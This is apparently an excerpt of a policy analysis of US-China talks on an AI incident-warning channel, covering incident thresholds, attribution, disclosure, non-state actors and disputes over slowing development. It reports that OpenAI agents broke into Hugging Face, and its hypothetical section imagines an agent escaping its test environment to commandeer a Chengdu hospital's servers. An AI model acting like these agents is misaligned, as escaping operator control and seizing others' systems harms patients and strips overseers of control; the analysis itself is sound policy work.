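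Wang notes that CNN published the story two days before He and Bessent met, and suggests that it led to the channel. The timing is weak evidence, because Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May and neither government has connected the two events. The story is more useful for testing what the word "incident" should cover. No AI system escaped anyone's control, nobody was hurt, and the mistake was partly human, but an event like this could still start a fight between the two countries. China would want to know about it, and the Pentagon would have strong reasons not to report it.

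Companies have to report AI incidents to their governments before the governments can warn each other. China's guidelines on AI incidents don't mention loss of control, and NIST's guidance adds no reporting requirements to existing law. Each government would also need an office to decide which reports to pass on to the other.

Bessent blamed OpenAI's management after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. "These labs must be responsible for their own behaviour," he told CNBC, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's Chinese version of his remarks. The principle is sensible, but a company that expects blame for an incident has a reason to report it late unless the law punishes silence more heavily than the incident itself.

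EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. According to Wang, Bessent leads the US side, but no Chinese official had clearly taken charge by late September. He adds that the two governments had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one of them could set the threshold alone.

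### A hypothetical case: an agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company gives an AI agent a long programming job. The agent needs more computing power, so it gets out of its test environment and into the servers of a hospital in Chengdu, where it runs its own programs. The hospital's scanners slow down, and doctors send emergency patients elsewhere for six hours, but nobody dies.

Whether the United States has to warn China depends on the threshold. If only incidents at the level of national security count, it probably doesn't, because the disruption was limited to one hospital for an afternoon. If "serious" refers to harm, officials could argue either way. If the test is whether an agent has left its operators' control and entered a foreign system, the United States has to warn China even if no patient noticed.

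The last test, based on the agent's behaviour, can be applied immediately, though it will produce more false alarms. In the first hour the company may know only that its agent is missing and has connected to an address in China. It can't yet know that the address belongs to a hospital, or how many patients are waiting. With a threshold based on harm, officials would usually learn whether they should have called only after the call would have been useful.

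Attribution is harder. The hospital's engineers can see commands arriving from rented servers in Singapore, but the sender could be a criminal, an American intelligence agency or a runaway AI agent. After the Snowden disclosures, a Chinese official would not start by assuming it was a runaway agent. An American warning that identified the agent within a few hours could stop the Chinese side from preparing to respond to an attack nobody ordered.

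But a spy agency caught in the act could offer the same explanation. So the warning would need to include details China could check, such as the agent's addresses and the times it was active, which the hospital could compare with its own records. A match would show that the Americans knew which program was responsible, but not that nobody had sent it there on purpose. The best evidence on that point would be the company's record of the agent's instructions, which the company would be reluctant to show to a foreign government.

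The third problem is how much to disclose about the break-in. If the United States explained which flaw the agent used, the hospital could repair it, but Chinese intelligence would also learn how to enter every other hospital with the same software, including American ones. If it kept the flaw secret, the hospital would remain exposed. China also has secrets to protect, especially if the hospital treats soldiers. A first warning could give only the agent's location, its arrival time, whether its operators had stopped it, and a contact. The two sides could discuss the flaw later, perhaps after the software's maker had fixed it.

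The case is different if the model is Chinese and the victim is American. Someone in a third country might download a Chinese open-weight model, build an agent from it and lose control of the agent, which then enters the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no record of this and might never hear about it. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models", but China could not give a warning in this case because the Americans would know first. The two governments therefore need to be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings, and a government that receives a question must be obliged to answer it.

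If the hospital were in Nairobi, neither government would have promised to tell Kenya anything. On 28 September a foreign reporter raised the broader problem, asking whether the bilateral arrangement could serve as a framework for the world and whether China had moved towards the narrower American approach. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance and was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

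### Non-state actors

Both governments fear that private groups will use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons, and American officials put this concern first. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", as Geopolitechs quotes him. In September he mentioned non-state actors again, along with runaway agents.

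The Chinese term for "non-state actor" is *fei guojia xingweiti* (非国家行为体), which Chinese diplomats know well from arms control. In 2004 the UN Security Council, including China and the United States, voted unanimously for resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. The resolution defines them as people or organisations acting without the lawful authority of any state, and no other term in these talks has a definition that both governments have already voted for.

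The definition still needs some care because, read literally, it could include private companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba. It also leaves unclear whether hackers who sometimes work for a government and sometimes for themselves are covered. The two governments also disagree about particular groups. China regards the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant organisation, as a terrorist threat, while the United States removed it from a list of terrorist organisations in 2020 because it saw no credible evidence that the group still existed. A duty to act against named groups would bring this dispute into the AI talks.

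A larger difficulty is that Bessent's aim would restrict who may have a model, while Xi's would restrict what people may do with it. Bessent wants to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models, and aisafetychina quotes him as describing the talks as "aimed at halting proliferation". Xi asked Trump in September to work together to prevent people from abusing AI or using it maliciously.

The difference matters because anyone, including a terrorist, can download an open-weight model. A promise to keep capable models away from non-state actors would therefore require China to stop its companies from publishing these models, which have won them users around the world. American companies that sell access to closed models would have to change much less. Cai anticipated this in May, when she warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models,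 among other things.

The two governments would find it easier to agree first to prevent misuse by non-state actors and then choose specific measures, such as sharing information about a criminal group that has used AI against hospitals. This would let them start cooperating before solving the problem of open models.

### Brakes, pacing and racing

Language about the pace of AI development has fared much worse than language about incidents. After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and CBS News quotes him as estimating the American lead at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. In May he had told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while competing, though he wanted some.

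Chinese officials also talk about brakes, but not in the way Trump does. For Trump, using the brakes means losing the race. Ambassador Xie Feng's advice is to check the brakes before setting off, which assumes that the car is going to move. An American president could accept that advice without slowing anything down, if both sides understood it as a request for a reliable way to stop a dangerous system.

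Beijing has not asked for a slowdown either. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* translates Xi as saying during his visit that the two countries should "develop and manage AI for good". The Chinese is *fazhan hao, guankong hao* (发展好、管控好), literally "develop well, manage and control well". According to 联合早报, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV explained that the first half referred to technical progress and the second to the risks of abuse and loss of control. The phrase is an instruction to pursue both development and control, much like the older formula on development and security.

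Xi also told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths and not guard against each other, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Chinese scholars also object to racing. Xiao, for example, thinks the "AI race" narrative increases mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives. But a country can object to a race without agreeing to slow down, particularly if it is behind.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slowdown together with continued chip controls. An American reader who shares his fears can see the logic, since a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it, but to a Chinese reader the argument makes American safety depend on China staying behind.

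Simple arithmetic shows why better phrasing wouldn't help. The calculation uses Trump's middle estimate, a lead of a year and a half, and assumes steady progress.

- If neither country slows down, China reaches today's American level in 18 months.
- If both work at half speed, China needs 36 months to reach it, so the present ranking lasts twice as long.
- If only the United States works at half speed, China catches up with it completely in 36 months.

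Beijing has reason to reject the second arrangement, and Washington has reason to reject the third. Real progress is less regular than this, and the size of the lead is disputed. Wang cites a chatbot ranking on which the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. But any agreement about speed changes how long the leader stays ahead, so neither government can discuss it only as a safety issue.

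American officials do accept one form of slowdown. Bessent told CNBC that AI laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, and in the same answer he held OpenAI responsible for its agents. He was talking about a company's duty to control its own product, which would give no foreign government a say in American development. Trump's position after Shenzhen was less clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

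A warning about an incident avoids most of this because it doesn't slow anyone down. In Wang's comparison, the hotline deals with collisions and leaves the race alone. The two issues have stayed separate despite some tension. On 8 September, according to Wang, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation (training a model on the output of a competitor's), but the Chinese team still came to New York.

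Depending on how negotiators define it, "incident" could still become a competitive term. If it covered only the most advanced models, American companies would do most of the reporting, and China would mainly learn from their reports. If it covered every misuse of an open-weight model, most of the reporting would fall to China. If it included distillation, the channel would become another place to make accusations. Negotiators could test a draft definition by applying it to the past year's known cases and counting how many warnings each government would have had to send.
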